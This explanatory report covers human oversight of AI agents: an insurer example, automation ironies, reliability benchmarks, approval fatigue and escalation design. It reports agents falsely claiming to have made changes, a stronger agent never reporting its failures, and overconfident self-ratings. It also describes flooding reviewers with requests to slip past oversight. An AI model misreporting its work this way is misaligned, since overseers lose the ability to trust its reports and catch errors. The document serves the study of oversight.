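# Human oversight of AI agents on unusual cases, and the skills needed to intervene

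## Why people are left with the unusual cases

Human oversight of an AI agent means watching what the agent does, judging whether it is right, and stopping or correcting it when it is wrong. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and choosing its own actions. Most agents consist of a language model and a surrounding program, called the scaffold, which lets the model search records, run code or make payments. The scaffold returns the result of each action to the model, which then chooses the next one. A chatbot can draft a letter to someone who has made an insurance claim, while an agent can also send the letter and pay the claim.

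Suppose an insurer's agent settles 10,000 claims a day, of which 9,500 are routine (a cracked windscreen, a stolen bicycle) and 500 are unusual. It reads each claim, looks up the policy, compares the repair estimate with the photographs, decides the amount and pays it. The insurer employs 20 reviewers, who check the agent's work or step in when it fails. A review takes 6 minutes and costs $8. An error that nobody catches costs $2,000. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

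An unusual case, or edge case, is one unlike most of those on which the developers built and tested the agent, so a case that is unusual for the agent may be familiar to a person. For example, if a pipe bursts in a house whose owner has turned the ground floor into a bakery, it may be unclear whether the household policy or the business policy should pay. The agent may never have seen such a claim, while an adjuster with twenty years in the job has seen a dozen. The agent will still settle many unusual claims correctly, and it will sometimes get a routine windscreen claim wrong. A real insurer also has to work out which claims belong to the 9,500 and which to the 500, because nobody can give it a list of the cases its developers failed to think of.

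### How much agents do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress with the 50% time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

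Succeeding half the time is a poor standard for paying claims, though. METR also publishes an 80% horizon but not a 99% one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones. An insurer would want to know how often an agent fails on work it nearly always does well, and the headline figure gives little idea of that.

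Performance also varies by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, although newer models had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

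### Approving, watching and auditing

People can oversee an agent before it acts, while it acts or afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the field's usual names for these roles. A person *in the loop* approves each decision. A person *on the loop* watches and steps in on exceptions. A person *over the loop* sets the objectives and reviews results in bulk.

If a reviewer does nothing, a claim that needs approval stays unpaid, while a claim that is only being watched gets paid. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which borrows a taxonomy from Baum and Laux, treats approval and watching as different in kind. The approver is a necessary part of the process, while the watcher stands outside it and can prevent, change or override its result. Under this taxonomy, periodic review is delayed watching. The delay matters a good deal to an insurer,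 since an auditor who finds a bad payment on Friday has to try to recover money that went out on Monday.

Approval gives the most control and takes the most time. At 6 minutes each, approving all 10,000 claims would take 1,000 hours a day, or 50 hours for each of the 20 reviewers. Approving only the 500 unusual claims would take 50 hours a day, or two and a half per reviewer, which is easy if a person or system has already picked out the right 500. These figures assume one approval per claim, but the agent takes several actions on each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rules out approving every action of an agent on a long task and warns that approval at high volume degrades into rubber-stamping.

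Watching requires a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones, and such signals are hard to find. Auditing scales well, but it requires a full record of what the agent did and detects harm to individual customers late. The book recommends combining all three approaches according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

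Reviewers also differ in what they can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level mistake in carrying it out. A reviewer may approve "pay the repair estimate less the deductible" and have no way of knowing that the agent then took the deductible from the wrong policy.

The reviewer can also be the system's user. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a cycle of monitoring, deciding and intervening, and treats overseer as a role rather than a job title. For example, a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system and overrides its bad readings is both its user and its overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that ordinary users also take on both roles when agents stop to ask them for permission.

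Two numbers describe how well a reviewer spots errors. The hit rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that the reviewer wrongly marks as an error. Both are needed, because a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting every settlement, or avoid all false alarms by approving every one. Approving everything is also hard to notice from outside, because when the agent is good, approval is nearly always the right decision.

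### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry that people are badly placed to do this job is older than AI agents. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set it out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. In her account, a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and inefficient automates as much as possible. The operator gets whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support for doing them. Broadly, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced.

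Taking over requires skills that people no longer use in their new job. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent long enough watching may be a beginner again. People also recall knowledge quickly when they use it often, and Bainbridge adds that they develop knowledge of how a process behaves only by using it and seeing whether it worked. They mostly forget what they are taught in a classroom without practical exercises.

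An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over in a hurry must act on minimal information. Something is probably wrong with the plant by then, so the usual actions may not work and the operator needs more skill than average.

Bainbridge also doubted that people can monitor well. Citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A worse problem is that the company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator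 to check it. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because the operator cannot redo the computer's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge mentions "some concern" that the automated plants of the day were monitored by former manual operators and were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, oversight will look most effective in the first years after automation, and an organisation that judges it by those years will overestimate how well it will work later.

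Her remedy was a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people, because those people rarely have to step in.

The paper supports its argument with a handful of older studies, but has no measurements of operators getting worse over the years. Some of it applies to plants and cockpits but not to claims, which do not oscillate and can usually wait an hour. Bainbridge found people impressive problem solvers when they had no time pressure, which should favour a claims reviewer over a control-room operator. The point about knowledge applies more easily to other work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from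 2026, applies it to AI with the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI system. The piece raises the fair question of when the lawyer loses the ability to notice what a contract has left out, but has no data to answer it.

### The argument in four steps

Bainbridge's reasoning, carried over to agents, comes to this:

1. An agent's failures concentrate in unusual cases.
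2. Handling those cases takes expertise.
3. Expertise needs practice.
4. Automation removes the practice.

If all four steps hold, people end up responsible for the cases they are least able to handle. Each step is an empirical claim that can be true in one workplace and false in another, so the argument needs care even though it sounds almost self-evident.

There is some evidence that agents' failures cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. This doesn't establish whether the tasks it always failed were also the unusual ones. Even if unusual cases are harder, they may not account for most errors. The insurer handles nineteen routine claims for every unusual one, so an unusual claim has to be more than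 nineteen times as likely to go wrong as a routine one before unusual claims account for most of the errors. A team that reviews only unusual claims could therefore miss most of the errors.

Expertise may also be unnecessary, because what is hard for an agent may be easy for anyone. In January, METR (2026) noted that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks, partly because of the models' poor perception. If an agent misreads an upside-down photograph, anyone at the insurer who can see the photograph can correct it. The case of the bakery with the burst pipe does require expertise.

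Few people dispute that expertise requires practice, but it is unclear what kind. Bainbridge thought that a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that a realistic one was needed only for training fast, accurate reactions. An insurer's reviewers could practise on years of old claims with known outcomes. If that maintains their skills, losing the live work matters much less.

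Automation may not remove practice at unusual cases. Bainbridge acknowledged that operators get plenty of experience on the job where alarms are frequent. If all 500 unusual claims reach the insurer's reviewers, each reviewer handles 25 a day, whereas an adjuster settling the old mix by hand saw one unusual claim in every twenty. By that count, the reviewers get more practice at hard cases. But they no longer see ordinary claims every day, and may lose their sense of what a normal claim looks like. They may also be checking the agent's answers instead of working out their own, and it is far from obvious that checking exercises the same skill.

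The 20 reviewers' experience also matters. If all of them settled claims by hand for ten years before the insurer introduced the agent, the insurer could lose its source of practice on the first day and see no effect in its error figures until those reviewers start to retire.

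## Finding where an agent fails

Unusual claims produce most of the insurer's errors when the agent fails on them more than nineteen times as often as on routine claims. Several causes can push the ratio that high, and they tend to act together.

### Why failures gather in unusual cases

Unusual cases are scarce in both training and testing. Language models learn from text in which a few subjects come up constantly and most come up rarely. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that larger models do better on average but still fail on rare and specialised knowledge, and that the usual tests obscure those failures. If the insurer tries its agent on 1,000 past claims before launch, about 50 will be unusual, and perhaps one will involve a business in someone's home. The developers learn very little from that one claim,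 whether the agent gets it right or wrong.

An agent also works from written instructions, and whoever wrote them had particular cases in mind. The insurer might instruct the agent to pay for burst pipes under the household policy and send business losses to the commercial team, without saying what to do about the house with the bakery. The agent then has to choose, and it might not ask anyone. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a test of customer-support agents, found that when a request left out details, agents guessed default values, closed tickets early or handed the case off instead of asking a question. Better instructions would only partly help, because in most of the test's failures the agent already had the rule it needed.

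Sometimes the case is familiar but the surroundings have changed, as when a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights and driverless taxis stopped in the road. For a claims agent, the change is more likely to be a new policy wording or a repair-estimate service that renames a field. Such a change can suddenly make thousands of routine cases unusual. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing even though no single component appears to have broken.

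Errors also compound over a long task. If an agent has to get *n* steps right, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A task with twenty steps that each succeed 99.5% of the time succeeds about 90% of the time. If one of those steps is unusual and succeeds only 80% of the time, the task's success rate drops to 0.995¹⁹ × 0.8, or about 73%, and its failure rate nearly triples.

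Unusual cases may also take more steps. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) analysed a multinational company's log of 251,734 purchasing cases. The median case had 5 recorded events, but about one in a hundred had 24 or more. An agent that got each step right 99.5% of the time would complete 98% of the 5-step cases and 89% of the 24-step ones.

The formula assumes that an agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents sometimes do, so their results are better than it predicts, but they also build on their mistakes. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, a 2026 benchmark of office workflows, describes agents that looked for an existing record under the wrong identifier, found nothing and created a new one. An insurer's agent that did this would create a second claim for the same burst pipe, and might then carry out every later step correctly but on the wrong claim.

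Finally, selection leaves the rarer faults in place, because developers fix the ones they see most often. Suppose a new claims agent has one fault that spoils 200 claims a day, and a hundred others that each spoil one claim every two days. The insurer notices the big fault within a week and fixes it. Errors fall from 250 a day to 50, but those that remain are much harder to learn from, because each is of a type that any one reviewer will hardly ever see.

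### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

An average success rate does not show which cases an agent fails on. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of its cases has the same score as one that fails on a random tenth. A company can send the first agent's bad tenth to a person, but it cannot do this for the second agent because it cannot predict which cases will fail.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore took four properties from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured them separately from accuracy. The group, at Princeton University, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning,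 and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. (The airline set had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.)

*Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. The researchers ran each task five times. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A task with four successes in five runs scores only 0.36. The researchers also compared the agent's actions, their order and the cost of each run.

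To measure *robustness*, they changed something that should not matter and divided the agent's success rate after the change by its rate before it. They injected tool failures with a probability of 20%, renamed and reformatted data fields, and reworded each instruction five ways.

*Predictability* is whether an agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. An agent with good discrimination gives higher ratings to its successes than to its failures. An agent can have one without the other. For example, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and rates every task at 80 is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which cases to check.

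*Safety* here means only how often an agent breaks a rule, such as refunding more than the customer paid, and how serious the violation is. A language model read the record of each run and graded the violations. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the catastrophic failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools and reformatted data, but some still had trouble when a request was reworded. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate. On τ-bench, though, most models' confidence ratings identified failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. This is a problem for an insurer that relies on its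 agent to flag its own doubtful claims. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows accuracy ranging from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrow partly because robustness makes up a third of the score, and the least reliable agent scored 0.92 on robustness, against 0.94 for the most reliable, which left little room to improve. A high consistency score doesn't always mean that an agent performs well. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, close to the top-ranked agent's 0.83, presumably because it failed so regularly.

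The study also does not sort its tasks into usual and unusual ones, though it grades some by difficulty. It therefore shows that agents perform unevenly, but not that unusual cases are the reason.

### Results on newer models

Tests of later models mostly find the same unevenness, including one on work close to the insurer's. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 simulated business tasks, 100 of them in car insurance, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of its attempts but got only 47.5% of the tasks right all 20 times. Car insurance was the hardest of the five fields on average. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 69% of retail attempts but only 8% of car-insurance attempts, so a retailer's recommendation would have misled an insurer.

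The 47.5% is more encouraging than it looks because Opus 5's failures were concentrated on certain tasks, which gives a company some hope of finding them. If every attempt at every task had had the same 66.5% chance of success, Opus 5 would have got all 20 attempts right on about 0.03% of tasks. Instead, all its failures fell on roughly half the tasks, where it failed nearly two attempts in three.

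On many tasks, however, an agent's results vary between runs. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 44% of tasks on all eight runs and 13% on none, and its results on the other 43% varied. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, results varied on 63% of tasks. The best counter-evidence comes from the 467 tasks in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), where the strongest models' scores fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when they had to succeed on all five runs rather than one, although the smaller GPT-5.4 mini's score fell by 26.3. Those tasks are chains of calls to other software, and such regular work may be easier to repeat.

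Two agents with the same score can also fail on different tasks. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test on business software for managing customers, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each passed 451 of 555 tasks. There were 181 tasks that at least one model failed, but only 34 that all three failed. An insurer that replaces its model with an equally good one should expect different failures, and what its reviewers have learned about where the old one went wrong may mislead them.

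### Goal, plan and execution

These tests mostly check the agent's result, but an agent can reach the right result by the wrong method. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh say this happens in the "goal-plan-execution gap". A person gives an agent a goal, and the agent makes a plan and carries it out with its tools. It can misread the goal, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly. Someone who looks only at the output may not see any of these errors.

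Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a computational biology team that was testing coding agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. With a different fly, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

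The lead researcher also described an error that is even harder to see. To label when a fly's leg is on the ground and when in the air, an agent may have to pass data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. If the agent overlooks the difference, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

The team argued about how much of the method to put in the prompt. The agent did a little worse with a minimal prompt, which gave only the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt, with intermediate steps and helper functions, cost more to run and risked giving the agent the solution. The insurer faces the same choice. Only an experienced adjuster could write instructions detailed enough to settle the bakery claim, and that adjuster could have settled it themselves.

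We can't tell from a few incidents in one laboratory how common such errors are, but the incidents do show that a correct payment is weak evidence of a sound method. If the agent priced the bakery's ruined oven as a domestic one and a second mistake happened to cancel the first, the claim would pass any check on the total, but the agent might still get the next bakery's payment wrong.

### Failures on ordinary work

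Agents also fail at ordinary tasks, such as meeting deadlines, so it is easy to overstate how concentrated failures are in unusual cases. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as office workers, counted 573 failed checks in which an agent waited past a known deadline. In another 205, an agent refunded, approved or filed something after a superficial reading of the record, without cross-checking it.

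Agents still fail more often than they succeed on open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent managed 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Despite this large improvement, the agent still fell short on most projects. At that failure rate, somebody has to check every project, so there is no point in searching for the unusual ones.

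Variation between identical runs further weakens the idea that failures are concentrated in certain types of case. If an agent settles an insurance claim correctly today but would get the same one wrong tomorrow, the type of claim cannot fully explain the error, though it can still explain much of it. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) divides its tasks into groups named "go", "divert" and "stop". Of its 13 agents, 11 never made every decision correctly three times in a row on any "divert" task. The idea of concentrated failure probably fits best where an agent is already very good at most of its work, as the insurer's is with windscreens.

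### Estimating the error rates

No published benchmark can tell the insurer where its own agent fails. It has to find out from its own cases, by ordinary survey sampling:

1. Sort the logged cases into types.
2. Draw a random sample from each type, including cases the agent reported as successful.
3. Have experts judge every sampled case.
4. Work out the error rate for each type, and multiply it by the number of cases of that type.

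Sorting the cases is the hard part. Pal and Bhattacharya count how often each combination of circumstances and decision appears in the log. When they described a purchasing case only by its current step, they had 42 situations. Adding the type of item, the invoice-checking rule, the value, and whether a person or a computer was acting raised the number to 668. At that level of detail, 1.7% of decisions were of a kind that appeared fewer than 50 times, and 12.5% of a kind that appeared fewer than 1,000 times.

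They then simulated a simple agent that always took the most common next step. The share of past cases that had taken that step predicted the agent's accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points on average. This suggests that counting past cases could help find weak spots, but the simulated agent followed a copying rule rather than using a language model, and a step counted as correct only if it matched the next one in the log. An insurer could count combinations of policy, cause of damage, value and type of property. The bakery would appear as a household policy with commercial equipment, a combination with perhaps a dozen precedents.

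The experts need to see what the agent told the customer as well as what it paid. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), agents broke the rules in 918 runs, and in 290 of those they falsely claimed to have made a change. Because such a claim leaves the data unchanged, an auditor who samples only payments will miss customers who were told they had been paid but weren't.

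Suppose the insurer's experts judge 300 unusual claims and 300 routine ones. At 6 minutes and $8 each, this takes 60 hours and costs $4,800, though careful judging may well take longer. They find no errors among the routine claims and 36 among the unusual ones, an error rate of 12%, plus or minus about 4 percentage points.

The routine claims may still contain many errors, even though reviewers found none in the 300 they checked. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* claims without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Finding no errors in 300 claims is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of about 1%. That rate would mean 95 errors a day among the 9,500 routine claims, compared with 60 among the 500 unusual claims at their 12% rate. The insurer can't tell from these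 600 reviews which group produces most of its errors.

It needs a much larger sample of routine claims. If the experts judge 6,000 and find 12 errors, a rate of 0.2%, the true rate is likely to be between 0.1% and 0.35%. The top of that range is about 33 errors a day, which is fewer than even a low estimate for the unusual claims. Judging the sample takes 600 hours and $48,000, which is reasonable given the total cost of the errors.

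| | Claims a day | Error rate | Errors a day | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,500 | 0.2% | 19 | 24% |
| Unusual | 500 | 12% | 60 | 76% |
| All | 10,000 | 0.79% | 79 | 100% |

At $2,000 each, 79 errors cost $158,000 a day if nobody catches them, more than three times the price of the large sample. The agent's average accuracy is 99.2%, but the unusual 5% of claims produce 76% of the errors. At that share of claims, they produce most of the errors whenever their error rate is more than 19 times the routine rate, and here it is 60 times. If the experts had drawn 300 claims at random from the whole log, they would have seen about 15 unusual claims and two or three errors, too few to reveal any pattern. The 19 routine errors still matter, because a team that looks only at unusual claims will miss them and lose $38,000 a day.

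All these rates describe the agent as it was when the insurer tested it. Pan and colleagues treat such evidence as expired once the model, its reference material or its tools change, and a customer may not know that anything has changed. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems in three runs, but only 12 in a later one. The researchers could not tell whether the model had changed or its results simply varied that much. The insurer would be wise to judge a small sample of each type every week, and to repeat the full exercise whenever it changes the model, the policy wording or the tools.

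## Choosing which cases reach a person, and having someone free

The insurer now knows that its agent makes mistakes on 0.2% of routine claims and 12% of unusual ones. Its 20 reviewers can't look at all 10,000 claims a day, so the insurer has to decide which ones they see. It also needs a reviewer to be free when one of those claims arrives.

### When a review pays for itself

A review costs the same whatever the reviewer finds. It saves money only if the agent got the claim wrong and the reviewer notices. If the chance of an error is *p*, the reviewer's hit rate is *h* and an uncaught error costs *C*, a review saves *p* × *h* × *C* on average. The insurer should review a claim when that exceeds the cost of the review, *c*:

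*p* × *h* × *C* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*h* × *C*)

With a hit rate of 75%, the threshold is 8 / (0.75 × 2,000), or 0.53%. Reviewing an unusual claim costs $8 and saves $180 on average. Reviewing a routine one saves only $3, so the insurer should let it through. If reviewers catch only half the errors, the threshold rises to 0.8%. The insurer should therefore review fewer claims when reviewers catch fewer errors, although a manager who hears that they are missing errors will probably order more reviews.

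The rule requires the error rate for the type of claim, because the overall average is misleading. The error rate across all 10,000 claims is 0.79%, above the 0.53% threshold, so reviewing a randomly chosen claim appears worthwhile. Doing so saves $11.85 on average, but $9 of that comes from the one claim in twenty that is unusual.

The rule also leaves out false alarms. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of correct settlements, and each wrong rejection costs $100 in delay and rework, each review costs about $5 more. The threshold at a 75% hit rate then rises to about 0.86%.

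When more claims are worth reviewing than reviewers can handle, the insurer can rank them by how much each review saves per dollar. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a similar ranking for answers from language models. They multiply the chance of an error by its severity and by how easily someone could fix it, then divide by the cost of the review. They tested the ranking on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and could review only 144. Nearly all the answers selected were wrong under both this ranking and one based on risk alone, but the evidence could correct only about 43 of the errors selected by risk alone, compared with 102 under the new ranking.

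However, the new ranking left unreviewed every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence, because such errors are hard to fix. An insurer that used it might send its reviewers the mistyped amounts and leave the bakery case to the agent. The researchers also planted the errors and set the repair rules, so the test does not show what human reviewers could fix.

### Approving everything

The simplest policy is to have a person approve every action, so nobody has to guess where the errors are. Coding agents often work this way because approving a command takes only seconds. The best evidence on approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them, comes from the use of these agents.

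Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so people could have accepted this many requests while still reading them.

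Anthropic's experiment is more informative. A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing permission requests with the checker. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to look dangerous.

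If the insurer's reviewers were that poor, the threshold for a worthwhile review would be 2.9%. At a hit rate of 5%, the threshold would be 8%. Even the unusual claims, at 12%, would then only just justify a review.

How much attention people pay depends on what they are approving. Claude Code's users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it showed them. A user can compare a plan with what they wanted, but a command may reveal little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests a session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code is in that file. The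 insurer's reviewers should therefore see the amount, the payee, the policy and what the agent left out, rather than a list of software calls.

A long run of approvals is also poor evidence that people trust an agent. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests because they were tired or short of time. If a company lets an agent do more on its own each time people approve its work, tired reviewers will gradually give it permissions that nobody decided to grant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex.

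Checking more cases can lead an organisation to catch fewer errors if the extra reviews make reviewers worse. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modelled a reviewer who tires as requests pile up, and found that safety was highest at a moderate rate of escalation (passing cases from the agent to a person). An attacker could exploit the same effect by flooding the reviewer with requests before submitting a harmful one. The result comes from a model, and Turan presents it as a reason to run a study with people.

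Experienced users seem to move from approving each action to watching the agent work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's usage data, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than newcomers but also interrupted the agent more often. That may be a sensible use of attention when a programmer is following the work on screen, but nobody at the insurer is following 10,000 claims.

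### Random samples and fixed rules

A random sample is a poor way to catch errors. If the insurer's reviewers took 825 claims at random each day, they would see six or seven of the 79 errors. The insurer still needs its small weekly sample to measure error rates, because with every other method reviewers check only claims where somebody expects trouble.

Fixed rules send a case to a person based on what is at stake, such as a large payment or a refusal, however likely the agent is to be wrong. These rules are easy to audit and don't depend on the agent noticing its own mistakes. The review rule also supports them, because with a 75% hit rate and the routine error rate of 0.2%, a review is worth paying for once an error would cost more than about $5,300.

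Rules fail on cases that look small or that nobody foresaw. A modest claim from the house with the bakery would fall below any limit on value, and an agent that splits one large payment into three could stay below it too. Rules that only require the agent to ask a person also save little work.

In an experiment comparing rules with other methods, Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, another relied on automated review, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

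The group with rules blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133.

Having people approve each action worked slightly better than automated review in Yan's study, whereas Anthropic's testers did far worse than its checker. The tasks differed, and Yan's participants also had a lighter load, with only 18 requests to consider. People may be reasonably good at approving a small number of actions they understand.

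### Letting the agent ask for help

An agent can also stop and ask a reviewer. It may notice a problem halfway through a claim that no rule would have picked out at the start, and reviewers spend no time on claims the agent has no questions about. But this only works if the agent recognises that it is missing something.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 300 software and database tasks. In each task, they removed, contradicted or made vague three to five pieces of necessary information. The agent could not guess these details, but it could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only relevant questions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the information, but only 39% when it had to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%.

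The test also penalises agents for asking irrelevant questions. An agent's score is the harmonic mean of the share of gaps it resolves and the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that resolved four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, four of them relevant, would score only 14.5%. At the insurer, answering that many questions would take up the reviewers' day.

Newer models are much better at knowing when to ask. In December 2026, the best model on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* scored about 80 out of 100 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38 and GPT-5.4 scored below 10. The claim that agents do not know when to ask was fair in April but is now largely out of date for tasks like these.

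The agent's instructions and scaffold also matter a lot. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions on when to ask and raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 7% to 53%. Similar tuning raised Claude Code's from 3% to only 15%, and instructions that helped one agent could make another worse, so the insurer would have to test its instructions on its own agent.

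HiL-Bench also tests a favourable case, because every gap in it has a definite answer. An agent that finds a valid household policy for the house with the bakery may see no gap at all. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered web tasks so that things went wrong partway through. In one, an agent submitted a return, received a forged message that the return had succeeded, and finished without checking the order. Four of the six agents that worked from page text declared 99–100% of the altered tasks complete, but 54–85% of the runs they declared complete had failed.

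A more capable agent may be less likely to report its failures. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on 361 computer tasks. The weaker one reported failure 142 times. The stronger one failed on 71 tasks but never reported a failure. Two models from different developers don't establish a trend, but an insurer that upgrades its agent can't assume that fewer requests for help mean fewer errors.

### Setting a confidence threshold

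Alternatively, the insurer can have the agent rate its confidence on every claim and send the claims with the lowest ratings to a person. This is cheap, and the insurer can adjust the threshold to suit the number of reviewers on duty.

Agents tend to rate their own chances of success far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software tasks and asked each model to estimate the chance that its own solution was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average and succeeded on 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and succeeded on 22%.

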